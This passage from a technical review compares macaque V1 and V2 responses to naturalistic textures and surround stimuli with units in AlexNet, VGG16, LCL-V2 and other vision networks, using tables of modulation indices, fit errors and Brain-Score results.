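The modulation index averaged about 0.12 in V2 and about 0 in V1. An index M corresponds to a response ratio of (1 + M) ÷ (1 − M), so a neuron with the average V2 index fires about 27 per cent more to a texture than to its matched noise. Individual neurons varied widely, and the preference for texture was statistically significant in 63 per cent of V2 neurons and 15 per cent of V1 neurons. Some texture families produced a much larger index than others, and people found those families easier to tell from noise. Across the 15 families, the correlation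 between human sensitivity and the average index was 0.62 for V2 and 0.21 for V1. The link is less consistent for single decisions. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports that the activity in V1 and V2 associated with a monkey's choices varied across animals and tasks.

When the physiologists cropped the textures to the classical receptive field, the index in V2 shrank but stayed above zero, so part of the preference comes from the surround. Ziemba and colleagues examined the surround's effect on V2 in 2018.

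In *Selectivity and tolerance for visual texture in macaque V2*, an earlier analysis of the same recordings, Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2016) divided the variance of each neuron's responses into variance between texture families and variance between samples of the same family. The variance between families was on average 0.4 times the variance within families in V1 and 0.63 times in V2. They also decoded the images from the responses of up to 100 neurons. V1 responses were better for identifying which of 15 samples of a family the monkey had seen, and V2 responses were better for identifying the family. V2 has larger receptive fields and fewer simple cells than V1, but these differences explained only part of the result.

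The textures separate V1 from V2 because of how they are made. The synthesis program passes a photograph through filters that resemble V1 simple and complex cells. It measures each filter's average response and how the outputs of filters with different orientations, scales and positions vary together. The textures match both kinds of measurement, but the noise matches only the first. A neuron that responds only to energy at one orientation therefore should not prefer the texture. To detect the difference, a neuron must combine several V1-like outputs and respond when they are active together. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* points out that the synthesis method is itself a two-layer model. At least some two-stage networks should therefore be able to detect the difference, so the informative results are how strongly a network does so, in which layer, and for which textures.

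### The second layer of AlexNet without fitting

The same paper, published in 2020, compared the recordings with a variant of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The researchers defined a layer as the output after convolution, rectification, pooling and normalization. They used the units at the four central positions of the feature maps, 192 in layer 1 and 512 in layer 2. They left out half of the filters in each layer because the corresponding first-layer filters mostly respond to colour.

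They adjusted both the network and the images to make the receptive fields of the network units and V2 neurons more similar in size. Halving the stride of the first convolution reduced the theoretical receptive field of a layer 2 unit from 67 to 39 pixels. Shrinking the textures by a factor of four reduced the average V2 receptive field, measured in image pixels, from about 150 to about 38. These adjustments slightly improved the match between the network and V2, though the results were qualitatively similar with full-size textures.

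They then drew 103 units at random, matching the number of recorded V2 neurons, averaged the units' modulation indices, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. Layer 1 averaged −0.04 and layer 2 averaged 0.18. The index was positive for 11 per cent of layer 1 units and 94 per cent of layer 2 units. Without any fitting to brain data, the index rises from the network's first layer to its second, as it does from V1 to V2, but the rise is larger in the network. An index of 0.18 corresponds to a response about 44 per cent stronger to texture than to noise, compared with 27 per cent in V2.

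The slightly negative index in layer 1 may come from rectification. Textures tend to concentrate their contrast in fewer places than noise does. For example, a filter might output 1, 1, 1 and 1 at four positions of a noise image, and 2, 0, 0 and 0 on the texture. The energy (the sum of the squares) is 4 in both cases, but the average output is 1 for the noise and 0.5 for the texture.

The network's preferences among the 15 texture families were similar to V2's but far from identical. The rank correlation between layer 2 and V2 was about 0.62 for an average random draw. V2 also grouped samples of the same family better. In a two-dimensional map of population responses, 103 V2 neurons visibly separated the families, while layer 2 needed about 2,000 units to do as well.

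The researchers tested whether the architecture alone could produce these results by replacing the learned weights with random ones. With a trained layer 1 and random weights in layer 2, the average index in layer 2 fell from 0.18 to 0.05. With random weights in both layers, it was 0.01. The preference for texture thus comes mostly from training on photographs, and training in both layers contributes to it. The network was trained to classify objects and never had to classify these textures.

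### Selecting units that match V2

An average over randomly chosen units can hide units that resemble V2 much more closely, so the researchers searched each layer for 103 units whose average index matched V2's for each of the 15 families. They used a greedy method, which repeatedly added whichever unit most improved the match. As checks, they also fitted a weighted average of all the units and a version that kept only the 103 units with the largest weights. The three methods mostly agreed, so the figures below come from the greedy one unless otherwise stated.

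The error is a distance over all 15 families together, so dividing it by the square root of 15, about 3.9, gives the typical error for one family. The best set of layer 2 units had an error of 0.22, or about 0.06 per family, while randomly drawn layer 2 units had 0.37, or about 0.10. For layer 1 the error was 0.63, or about 0.16 per family, which is larger than V2's average index of 0.12. No choice of layer 1 units helped, because nearly all of them have an index near or below zero, and an average of such values can't reach 0.12. With random weights in both layers, the error for layer 2 was 0.52. Stacking up to four random layers did not reduce it, and shuffling the trained weights within each filter gave only slightly better results than random weights.

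The researchers also took the output of layer 2 after each of its operations.

| Output taken after | Error | Rank correlation with V2 across families |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, complete | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Layer 2, rectification | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Layer 2, pooling | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Layer 2, normalization | 0.22 | 0.80 |

After the second convolution alone, before rectification, the error was still high. The researchers attribute this to the negative values in the output. A more basic reason is that a sum of layer 1 outputs has the same average for the texture and the noise if each output does. Suppose two layer 1 units, A and B, each have an output of 1 at half of all positions and 0 elsewhere. In the texture they are active at the same places, so over four positions their sum is 2, 2, 0 and 0. In the noise they are active independently, and the sum is 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1 in both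 cases. If a layer 2 unit subtracts 1 from the sum and then rectifies, it gives 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the texture and 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the noise. The averages are now 0.5 and 0.25, an index of 0.33. A convolutional layer can do this because each filter also has a learned constant that shifts its output before rectification.

Normalization seems to have little effect in the table, but when the researchers retrained the network without it, the error in layer 2 rose from 0.22 to 0.30, which cancelled most of the improvement from pooling. Normalization may therefore affect which filters the network learns more than it directly affects the texture preference. The researchers suggest that richer forms of normalization than AlexNet's, including ones that use the surround, may matter more for images that are less uniform than textures.

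### Layer 2 or layer 4

The two ways of comparing the network with V2 give different results for the deeper layers. The table lists the average index without fitting and the error after fitting for each layer of AlexNet and VGG16. The VGG16 layers are the outputs of its five pooling stages.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, average index without fitting | −0.04 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
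| AlexNet, error with 103 selected units | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| AlexNet, error with all units weighted | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| VGG16, error with 103 selected units | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| VGG16, error with all units weighted | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

In AlexNet, only layer 2 has an average index near V2's. After selection, layer 4 is the best match, with less than half the error of layer 2, although its typical unit hardly prefers textures. The researchers attribute this to the wide range of indices among units in the deeper layers. If some units have an index of −0.4 for a family and others 0.5, a suitable mixture can average almost any value in between. The target is only 15 numbers, and the search can choose 103 units from several hundred. A low error therefore shows that a layer contains a mixture that averages out to V2's values,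 but not that its units resemble individual V2 neurons, since the fit did not use any neuron individually.

The usual safeguard against this is to test the fit on new data. In their main test, the researchers left out one group of 15 images at a time, but the fit still included 14 other groups from the same family, with the same target value. A unit that responds similarly to all samples of a family will pass this test easily. They therefore ran a harder test on layer 2, leaving out a whole family and predicting its index from the other 14. The error rose from 0.22 to 0.32 and the rank correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.46. These results are still much better than layer 1's, but the error is only a little lower than the 0.37 for units drawn at random from layer 2, and the random units had a higher rank correlation, about 0.62. Ranking predictions from 15 separate fits may lower the correlation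 somewhat. Even so, most of the benefit of selecting units seems limited to the families used in the fit. The low errors for the deeper layers come from the easier test.

In VGG16, the match with V2 appears only at the third pooling stage, after seven convolutions. The most likely cause is again receptive field size. It is 44 pixels at that stage, close to the 39 pixels of layer 2 in the modified AlexNet, but only 16 pixels at the stage before. The researchers tried to shrink the textures further to suit VGG16's second stage, but the fits became very poor, perhaps because the images had lost too much detail. The same obstacle prevented a fair test of VGG-19's first layers against V1.

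The statement "layer 2 is V2" is therefore too broad. In a trained AlexNet, layer 2 is the first layer with a clear preference for naturalistic texture, and the only one whose average unit has a preference as strong as that of V2 neurons. In a network with smaller filters, the same preference appears several convolutions later. A fit to 15 averages also cannot show whether layer 2 or a higher layer matches V2 better.

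### A two-stage network trained one layer at a time

If V2 is only two stages from the image, a two-stage network should be able to model it. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* tested this in 2024 with LCL-V2, a network made of the first two convolutional stages of AlexNet. The researchers suspected that ordinary training for object recognition constrains the early layers too little, since many different early layers can lead to the same final answer. They therefore trained each layer on its own task, without category labels.

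The training program cuts a patch from a photograph and makes two altered views of it, with slightly different position, scale, brightness and contrast. The layer processes both views. Over a batch of many patches, the program calculates the correlation c(i, j) between feature i in one view and feature j in the other, and adjusts the layer to reduce this loss:

loss = sum over i of (1 − c(i, i))² + λ × sum over i ≠ j of c(i, j)²

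The first term is small when a feature has similar values for both views of a patch, so the layer learns to tolerate the alterations. The second term is small when different features are uncorrelated, which stops the layer from learning the same feature many times. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Layer 1 trains on views 48 pixels wide, each covering 60 to 90 per cent of the area of a small patch. Layer 2 has a harder task. Its views and patches are twice as wide, and each view covers 30 to 90 per cent of its patch, so the content is more complex and position and scale change more. The doubling follows the roughly twofold growth in receptive field size from V1 to V2. Unlike in ordinary backpropagation, the error signal for layer 2 does not reach layer 1.

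The researchers scored the model on Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks by how well they predict neural recordings and behaviour. Its V2 test uses the responses of the 103 neurons described above to the textures and noise, so the V2 score measures only how well a network predicts responses to this kind of stimulus. The figures below are the explained variance of the median neuron, after allowing for the noise ceiling.

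| Model | V2 explained variance |
|---|---|
| LCL-V2 | 0.417 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.402 |
| AlexNet, adversarially trained | 0.397 |
| AlexNet, ordinary training on object recognition | 0.353 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training on object recognition | 0.320 |

LCL-V2 had the highest V2 score of any model on Brain-Score in June 2024. Its lead over adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images with small changes chosen to fool them, is small, at about two standard deviations across the splits of the data. Its lead over the ordinary AlexNet is substantial. The researchers scored each deeper network by its best layer, so the two-layer LCL-V2 did better than any single layer of the full AlexNet. This supports a two-stage account of V2 more directly than the fits to 15 averages do. Recognition accuracy has no positive relation to V2 scores across the models on Brain-Score.

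To see where the improvement came from, the researchers first built a hand-made model of V1 with fixed oriented filters and pooling. It explained nearly 30 per cent of the variance in V2, which shows that much of what V2 neurons do resembles V1. They then selected the quarter of V2 neurons that this model predicted best and the quarter it predicted worst. It explained at most 4 per cent of the variance of any neuron in the worst quarter. All the networks also predicted these neurons poorly, but LCL-V2 explained about five percentage points more of their variance than the adversarially trained AlexNet, whose good overall score came mostly from the V2 neurons that behave like V1 neurons.

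LCL-V2 also ordered the texture families much as V2 does. Its modulation indices had a rank correlation of 0.90 with those of the neurons, compared with 0.56 for the adversarially trained AlexNet and 0.58 for the ordinary one. The ordinary AlexNet's correlation is close to the 0.62 that the other laboratory found with random draws from layer 2. But with only 15 families, the differences from LCL-V2 just reached significance (p = 0.040 and 0.047).

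The researchers varied the training to find out what mattered. An existing method that also trains each layer separately, but gives every layer the strong image alterations designed for whole networks, predicted V2 worse than ordinary training did, so separate training is not enough by itself. The V2 score was highest when both the patch width and the strength of the spatial changes doubled from layer 1 to layer 2, and fell when either was larger or smaller. Another loss function that pushes the representations of different images apart gave nearly the same score. A loss that only pulls two views of an image together, with no term that keeps images or features distinct, did much worse, especially in the second layer.

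To test the model on recognition, the researchers froze these two layers and trained the rest of AlexNet on object labels. The resulting network recognised 52.7 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 59.0 per cent for the standard AlexNet. On 17 kinds of distorted or restyled images, it recognised 49.2 per cent correctly, compared with 44.3 per cent for the standard AlexNet, and its errors matched people's more often.

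### V2 receptive fields built from V1 inputs

Training a network can show that two stages are enough to produce V2-like responses, but not that the brain combines its V1 inputs in the same way. Hassanpour and colleagues built a model from anatomical data instead. They made ten tracer injections into V2 in four macaques, and each injection labelled between 162 and 7,402 cells in V1. They modelled each labelled cell as a complex cell with its measured visual field position and preferred orientation, and a V2 cell as a weighted sum of these inputs. They set each weight by the similarity between the orientation tuning curves of the V1 cell and the V2 site, without fitting the weights to V2's texture responses or any others. Inputs with similar tuning got positive weights, and inputs tuned to the perpendicular orientation got negative ones.

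For the eight injection sites with complete data, the model predicted responses to held-out gratings with an average error of 16 per cent of the response range. Some of its V2 receptive fields looked like stretched V1 filters, and others had several differently oriented regions. The researchers then tested the model on 97 texture families. The modulation index averaged 0.19 for the model V2 cells and 0.16 for their V1 inputs, and the V2 average was higher at six of the eight sites. For each cell's best family alone, the averages were 0.48 and 0.33.

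The weak point in Hassanpour and colleagues' case for a purely linear sum is the V1 side of the model. Real V1 neurons have an average index near zero, but the model's V1 cells had 0.16, most of the V2 value. They attribute their high values to using a larger set of textures, rotating each texture and keeping the rotation with the clearest effect, and including only complex cells. The difference matters because a weighted sum of inputs that each respond equally to texture and noise would also respond equally to both. A sum can amplify an existing preference if some weights are negative. For example, if input A gives 10 to the texture and 8 to the noise (an index of 0.11) and input B gives 4 to both, then A minus B gives 6 and 4, an index of 0.2. The model therefore shows how V2 could strengthen a preference that some V1 cells have, but it is weaker evidence that V2 could create one by adding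 up its inputs.

Other models of V2 neurons include a second nonlinear step, like the rectification that made the difference in AlexNet. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing receptive field selectivity in area V2*, used filters that measure how V1 activity changes between neighbouring orientations, spatial frequencies and positions, then rectified and summed the filter outputs. The model reproduced, at least qualitatively, both V2's ordinary tuning to gratings and its higher sensitivity to naturalistic images. Oleskiw, Lieber and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-Layer Model Explains Higher-Order Feature Selectivity of V2 Neurons*, fitted a two-layer network of linear filters and nonlinearities to V2 neurons in two awake macaques. The stimuli were overlapping patches of grating, so the experimenters knew exactly which orientations and scales were present at each place. Both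 models were presented at conferences, but they agree with the network results that two stages, each with a nonlinearity, are enough.

All these models are feedforward, and the timing of responses in V1 and V2 supports that design. V2's preference for texture appears soon after its neurons begin to respond. V1's slight preference appears later in the response, as it would if V1 received it back from V2. The main evidence against a purely feedforward account comes from *Mesoscale functional organization and connectivity of color, disparity, and naturalistic texture*, in which texture processing in human V2 depended more on feedback from V4 than colour or depth processing did. Both findings may be right if the first wave of input creates the preference and feedback then strengthens it.

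### Textures, illusory contours and learning without labels

Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, tested a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to describe images using a limited set of features from which it can reconstruct them. Their network had two levels of features, and feedback from the upper level helped to determine the activity of the lower one. They trained it on small patches of natural images, without category labels or brain recordings.

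The lower level learned filters like those of V1 simple cells. The researchers tested the upper level by trying to read out which of 15 texture families an image came from, a task on which guessing is right about 7 per cent of the time. They compared their model with an untrained copy, a version that processed images without feedback, and CORnet, a feedforward network trained to recognise objects.

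| Model | Families correct from lower level (%) | Families correct from upper level (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with feedback | 19 | 88 |
| Same model, untrained | 29 | 8 |
| Version without feedback | 9 | 92 |
| CORnet, early layers | 13 | 98 |

The jump from the first level to the second appears in every trained model, with or without labels or feedback, but not in the untrained one. It seems to depend on learning from natural images with at least one nonlinear step beyond the V1-like stage. Because all three trained models show the jump, this texture test cannot determine which of them works most like the cortex.

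The model matches the recordings mainly in the direction of the difference between the two stages. Its modulation index was higher at the upper level (0.027) than at the lower one (−0.062), but the upper value is less than a quarter of V2's. The ratio of variance between texture families to variance within them was 2.1 at the upper level and 0.06 at the lower one. In monkeys it was 0.63 in V2 and 0.4 in V1, so the ratio differs far more between the model's two levels than between the two cortical areas.

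The models differed more in their responses to illusory contours. In a Kanizsa figure, four discs with missing wedges make people see the edges of a square that isn't there. Neurons in macaque V1 respond to such an edge, though less than to a real line. In the model with feedback, lower-level units responded to the illusory edge at 70 per cent of their response to a real one, and at 23 per cent when the researchers rotated the discs so that no square appeared. Setting the upper level to zero removed most of this extra response. The feedforward recognition network showed no extra response. A purely feedforward network can thus reproduce the texture preference but lack an effect that probably depends on feedback in the cortex.

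The AlexNet study tested neither V2's preference for angles nor border ownership, in which a neuron's response to an edge depends on which side of the edge the object lies. It listed figure-ground separation and combinations of orientations as the next things to compare with networks.

### Contrast, V4 and human texture categories

More recent recordings suggest that the preference for texture in V2 is less dominant than early comparisons implied. In *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025) recorded from small groups of neurons in V1, V2 and V4 of awake monkeys, using five texture families at seven contrast levels. They measured texture preference as d′, the difference between the average responses to texture and noise divided by the spread of the responses. At full contrast, the average d′ was −0.07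 in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4.

Contrast affected V2 responses more than texture did. V2 sites responded more on average to a high-contrast noise image than to a lower-contrast texture, although people can easily tell which of the two is the texture. Lee and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on groups of 32 sites, after removing the part of the population's activity that carried contrast. The classifier separated texture from noise well at almost all combinations of contrast when it used V4 sites, and was often right but performed much worse when it used V2 sites. The exact values depend on the stimuli, and the difference between V2 and V4 was smaller in an earlier set of sessions with 35 families and finer textures.

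The AlexNet study set all its images to the same contrast, so it couldn't show whether responses in layer 2 confound contrast with texture, as those in V2 do. In AlexNet, the average preference for texture peaks in layer 2 and drops to between −0.12 and 0.05 in layers 3 to 5, whereas in monkeys it is stronger in V4 than in V2. If layer 2 corresponds to V2, the average preference in later layers doesn't follow the increase from V2 to V4.

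A network's score on V2 recordings is also a poor guide to how well it captures the way people group textures. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) examined 12 networks, including AlexNet, VGG16 and several ResNets. They used 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 categories such as striped, bumpy and woven. For each photograph and layer, they calculated how strongly every pair of feature maps was active at the same positions. This resembles the statistics used to synthesise the textures, but with learned features in place of V1-like filters. They then used a clustering program to sort the results into 47 groups.

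The groups recovered at most about 2.7 bits of information about the human categories, roughly half of the 5.5 bits that a perfect match would give. Networks that recovered more did not have better Brain-Scores, either overall or for single areas, including V2. The correlation was −0.17 for the combined neural score and −0.23 for V1. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It also used the best of five layers in each network, usually the last, which may not be the layer that best predicts V2. The human categories are words for what a surface looks like, and such judgments may depend on areas well beyond V2.

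## Surround experiments on network units

The recordings that found similarities between network layers and V1 or V2 mostly used small images or images of one size, so they gave little information about how responses change when a stimulus extends beyond the classical receptive field. Surround effects are a harder test for a feedforward network because it lacks the cortex's horizontal and feedback connections. Any surround effect in AlexNet or VGG16 has to come from weighted sums, rectification and pooling.

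### What the surround does in V1

The measurements that network researchers try to reproduce come from anaesthetised macaques. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, measured each V1 neuron's receptive field in two ways. They first enlarged a circular grating and noted the smallest diameter that gave at least 95 per cent of the neuron's maximum response, which they call the grating summation field. This diameter marks how far out excitation still adds up. They then switched to a ring-shaped grating, widened its hole, and noted the hole size at which the response fell to 5 per cent of the maximum. This size marks how far out a stimulus can lie and still drive the neuron by itself.

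Stimuli that extended beyond the summation field reduced the response by an average of 38 per cent of its maximum. For neurons near the centre of gaze, the summation field averaged 0.8 degrees across and the surround 2.5 degrees. Both were larger further out in the visual field, but the surround stayed about 3.2 times as wide as the summation field.

The two methods often give different results. In 150 of 255 neurons, a ring entirely outside the summation field could evoke a response. One neuron had a summation field 1.3 degrees in diameter but began to respond to a ring once the hole was smaller than 2.7 degrees. A grating placed between these two diameters lowered the response by 20 per cent when added to the best central patch, but raised it to about 30 per cent of the maximum when added to a ring that was too far out to drive the neuron.

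Cavanaugh and colleagues explained this with two overlapping regions, an excitatory centre and a wider suppressive surround. Sensitivity in each region falls off as a bell curve, and the two interact by division:

response = centre strength × centre drive ÷ (1 + surround strength × surround drive)

The drives depend on how much of each region the stimulus covers, and the strengths depend on contrast. This accounts for a contrast effect in V1, where the summation field is on average about 2.5 times as wide at 6 per cent contrast as at high contrast. Suppose a small grating covers 80 per cent of the centre and 20 per cent of the surround, while a large one covers all of the centre and 80 per cent of the surround. Centre strength scales both responses equally, so it can be left out. At high contrast, with a surround strength of 3, the small grating gives 0.8 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 0.5 and the large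 one gives 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 0.29. At low contrast, with a surround strength of 0.1, they give 0.78 and 0.93. The neuron's preference shifts from the small grating to the large one, although neither region has changed size.

Two observations made division more plausible than subtraction. Only 2 of the 106 neurons with enough spontaneous activity fell below their spontaneous rate when large gratings suppressed them. The physiologists also varied the contrasts of centre and surround independently for 66 neurons, and a subtractive model gave the best fit for fewer than a quarter of them.

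Their companion paper, *Selectivity and Spatial Distribution of Signals From the Receptive Field Surround* (2002), reports tests of 34 neurons with every combination of eight directions of drift in the centre and eight in the surround. With the neuron's preferred grating in the centre, a surround with the same orientation and direction suppressed the response most, by about 40 per cent on average. A surround drifting the opposite way suppressed it about half as much, and one at right angles suppressed it least. In a test of 60 neurons, a perpendicular surround had no effect on average when the centre had high contrast, but it suppressed the response when the centre had low contrast.

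Cavanaugh and colleagues also conclude that the surround suppresses responses most when it matches the grating in the centre, rather than the grating the neuron prefers. In 27 of the 34 neurons, a centre grating 45 degrees away from the preferred direction still evoked a usable response, and the most suppressive surround usually matched that grating. For 17 neurons that responded to both directions of drift, reversing the centre tended to reverse the most suppressive direction in the surround.

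Suppression also depends on the position of the surround patches. The physiologists placed two small patches on opposite sides of the receptive field and moved them around it in 45-degree steps. Patches at the preferred orientation suppressed the response most when they lay beyond the ends of the receptive field, in line with the neuron's preferred bar. Patches at right angles to that orientation suppressed it most when they lay on the flanks. In both cases, suppression was strongest when the stripes pointed towards the centre. The effect varied between neurons, and only 42 of the 113 with measurable suppression had a strong position preference for patches at the preferred orientation.

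Surround suppression occurs in more than one type of V1 cell. *Characteristics and dynamical signatures of recurrent cortical circuits during context-dependent processing* reports it in several classes of inhibitory neuron, and *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity* describes it in spikes from human V2 and V3. *Distinct Mechanisms of Contextual Modulation for Dynamic Natural Scenes* summarises the general rule that, in visual areas from V1 upwards, similarity between centre and surround strengthens suppression, while dissimilarity weakens it or turns it into facilitation.

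### Giving a unit a centre and a surround

Pan and colleagues repeated these experiments on units of AlexNet and VGG16, which they trained on ImageNet. They replaced AlexNet's local response normalization with batch normalization, and VGG16 had no normalization. Neither network therefore had a step that divides a unit's response by the activity of other units, which is the operation that best describes V1.

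They tested the middle unit of each feature map and defined its centre by the physiologists' 95 per cent rule. The surround was a ring from 2 pixels outside the centre's edge to the edge of the theoretical receptive field. For the grating tests they left out units whose centre took up less than 30 per cent or more than 70 per cent of the theoretical receptive field. They also left out units whose tuning curves were practically flat, varying by less than 0.001.

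Under these rules, the first three layers of VGG16 had no suitable units, and the fourth had very few. A unit in the fourth layer has a theoretical receptive field of 14 pixels, so its centre must be between 4.2 and 9.8 pixels wide. After the 2-pixel gap on each side, even the smallest centre leaves a ring less than 3 pixels thick. From the third layer of AlexNet and the sixth of VGG16 onwards, about half the units passed.

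The grating results therefore describe the half of each layer that most resembles neurons in this respect. The 30 and 70 per cent limits also restrict the surround to between 1.4 and 3.3 times the width of the centre. The V1 average of 3.2 is close to the upper limit, so many real neurons would have failed the selection test. In some middle layers, many of the units with the clearest match between centre and surround had centres that covered only 20 to 50 per cent of the field, and the rule excluded those with the smallest centres.

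### Rotating the surround

In the first experiment, Pan and colleagues rotated a grating in the centre alone, then one in the surround alone, and finally one in the surround while the centre grating stayed at the unit's preferred orientation. In most layers of both networks, suppression was strongest on average when the surround's orientation matched the centre's. The exceptions were AlexNet's first layer and VGG16's fourth, which had too few suitable units. In some layers of VGG16, a mismatched surround even raised the response, as it sometimes does in V1.

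The correlation between the first and third curves is negative if the surround suppresses most at the orientations that excite the centre most. It is −0.858 in the V1 data that Pan and colleagues used for comparison, and it was significantly negative on average in every network layer they tested. Lowering the contrast of the centre reduced the difference between the effects of matching and perpendicular surrounds, as it does in V1.

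Pan and colleagues aligned every unit's curve at its own best orientation before averaging. This produces a peak even if the curves are pure noise, because each one is highest at the point of alignment. Most layers had low orientation selectivity. The evidence is the dip in the surround curve where the centre curve peaks, since the alignment does not force that dip.

Individual units varied a great deal. One unit in AlexNet's third layer had two preferred orientations, and its surround suppressed most at both. In other units, the most suppressive surround did not match the centre, or the curves were noisy and had no clear relation to each other. Suppression was weak in early layers and strong in late ones, and its strength was closest to V1's in AlexNet's third layer and VGG16's tenth. These two layers are at very different depths, but their theoretical receptive fields are nearly the same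 size, at 87 and 92 pixels, so receptive field size may again matter more than the number of layers.

The second experiment tested whether suppression follows the orientation of the centre grating. Pan and colleagues rotated the centre 15, 30 and 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation and measured the surround curve each time. From the sixth layer of VGG16 onwards, the dip in the average curve moved with the centre. The effect was weaker in AlexNet and absent from the early layers of VGG16. In some units the dip moved in the opposite direction, which nobody appears to have reported in the cortex.

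In untrained copies of AlexNet's third layer and VGG16's ninth, the centre curves still had the peak that alignment produces, but the surround curves were flat. When Pan and colleagues enlarged a grating to the full theoretical receptive field, most units in the untrained networks showed almost no suppression. In trained networks, most units had a suppression index close to 1, meaning that the large grating nearly silenced them. These results support the claim that learning from images, and not the architecture alone, produces surround suppression. However, suppression in the trained networks was stronger than in V1, where the average index is 0.38 and large gratings silence few neurons completely.

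### Searching for the most suppressive surround

Gratings are a poor choice for units that prefer curls, colours or parts of objects, so Pan and colleagues used an optimization program to design the stimuli in two steps.

1. The program starts with an image that is grey outside the centre. It calculates how the unit's response would change if each part of the centre changed slightly, adjusts the centre in the direction that raises the response, and repeats this 500 times.
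2. It then keeps the finished centre fixed and adjusts the surround in the same way, once to lower the response as far as possible and once to raise it.

To keep the images from turning into fine-grained noise that people can't interpret, the program builds them with the balance of coarse and fine detail found in natural images and shifts them randomly by up to 8 pixels at each step. It uses the unit's value before rectification, because an output that rectification has set to zero doesn't indicate how to change the image. The program can therefore keep lowering a value that is already negative, which doesn't change the unit's output after rectification, so some of the detail in these surrounds may not affect the rest of the network.

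The most suppressive surrounds mostly resembled the centre, sharing its colour scheme, stripe width or type of line. A swirl in the centre often had several swirls around it. The surrounds that raised the response looked different from the centre. Pan and colleagues measured this by correlating the average colours of centre and surround, and also the features that another network, ResNet50, extracted from each. The suppressive surround was closer to the centre than the facilitative one in every layer for colour, and in most layers for features. The feature result varied with the network and layer used to extract the features, and was consistent only in the early layers of VGG16. Units that preferred object-like shapes or features in a particular arrangement often did not fit the pattern.

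The researchers then swapped the red, green and blue channels of each optimal centre and searched for a new surround. In most layers of VGG16 after the fifth, the most suppressive surround took on the new colours, though it matched them less closely than it had matched the original ones. They also gave units a centre that suited a different unit, and in some units only, the most suppressive surround changed to match it. For example, one unit in the tenth layer preferred purple curves, but when its centre contained triangles, yellow curves or blobs, its most suppressive surround took on the same pattern. In untrained networks, the search returned images that looked like spectrally matched noise, with no other resemblance between centre and surround.

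Pan and colleagues offer the result as a prediction about higher visual areas, where nobody had searched for the most suppressive surround beyond a fixed set of candidates. They suggest a search that needs only a neuron's responses, since a physiologist can't calculate how those responses would change with each pixel. In *Statistics of natural scenes shape contextual modulation in the visual cortex*, Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues instead trained a network on responses recorded in mouse V1, used it to design suppressive and facilitative surrounds, and confirmed the predictions by showing the images to the mice.

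### How a feedforward unit can follow the centre

A first-layer unit of a network takes a weighted sum of the pixels and sets negative totals to zero. The centre and surround contribute separately to this sum, so the surround that gives the lowest total is the same whatever the centre contains. Earlier models of V1 avoided this limitation by dividing the centre's response by a signal from the surround. Pan and colleagues show that a second layer can achieve something similar without division.

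Their example has two input units and one output unit. Input 1 prefers pattern A and input 2 prefers pattern B. Each input adds 1 if its own pattern is in the centre and subtracts 0.8 if its own pattern is in the surround, and it ignores the other pattern. The output unit adds the two inputs after rectification, with a larger weight for input 1, here 1 against 0.5:

output = 1 × rectified input 1 + 0.5 × rectified input 2

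The output unit therefore prefers A in the centre. The last column gives the output if the inputs were not rectified.

| Centre | Surround | Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Output without rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A | B | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | blank | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | A | −0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| B | B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

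The A surround cuts the output from 1 to 0.2 when A is in the centre, and the B surround cuts it from 0.5 to 0.1 when B is in the centre. The other two combinations have no effect. The most suppressive surround therefore changes from A to B when the centre does. This happens because rectification lets a surround suppress only the active input. As the fifth row shows, input 1 is already silent when B is in the centre, so an A surround pushes it from 0 to −0.8, and rectification sets it back to 0. Without rectification, the negative value would pass through, and A would be the most suppressive surround for both centres.

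The example assumes that each input's surround already suppresses its own preferred pattern, which the network has to learn. Pan and colleagues looked for this suppression in AlexNet's second layer. For three example units, they inspected the weights that each unit applied across positions to the outputs of the six first-layer filters that contributed most to it. Most filters had weights of one sign in the middle and the opposite sign around it, which produces this kind of suppression. Three units are a small sample, but the untrained networks support the same conclusion, because their random weights lack this arrangement and the effect disappeared in them.

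Two layers are enough in principle, but in VGG16 the average unit didn't follow the centre until about the sixth layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that the early layers don't meet the assumption well enough. Receptive field size could also contribute, because a unit needs room for a distinct surround both in its own layer and in the layer below.

### Large textures in V2 and V4

Similarity between centre and surround does not fully explain surround effects in V2. Ziemba and colleagues recorded from 42 V2 neurons in three anaesthetised macaques while varying the diameter of naturalistic textures and spectrally matched noise. They masked the images instead of rescaling them, so the content at the centre of the receptive field stayed the same at every size. They also used drifting gratings for comparison.

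| Stimulus | Highest firing rate (spikes per second) | Rate at the largest size | Average suppression index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 35 | 12 | 0.74 |
| Spectrally matched noise | 28 | 17 | 0.51 |
| Naturalistic texture | 31 | 21 | 0.38 |

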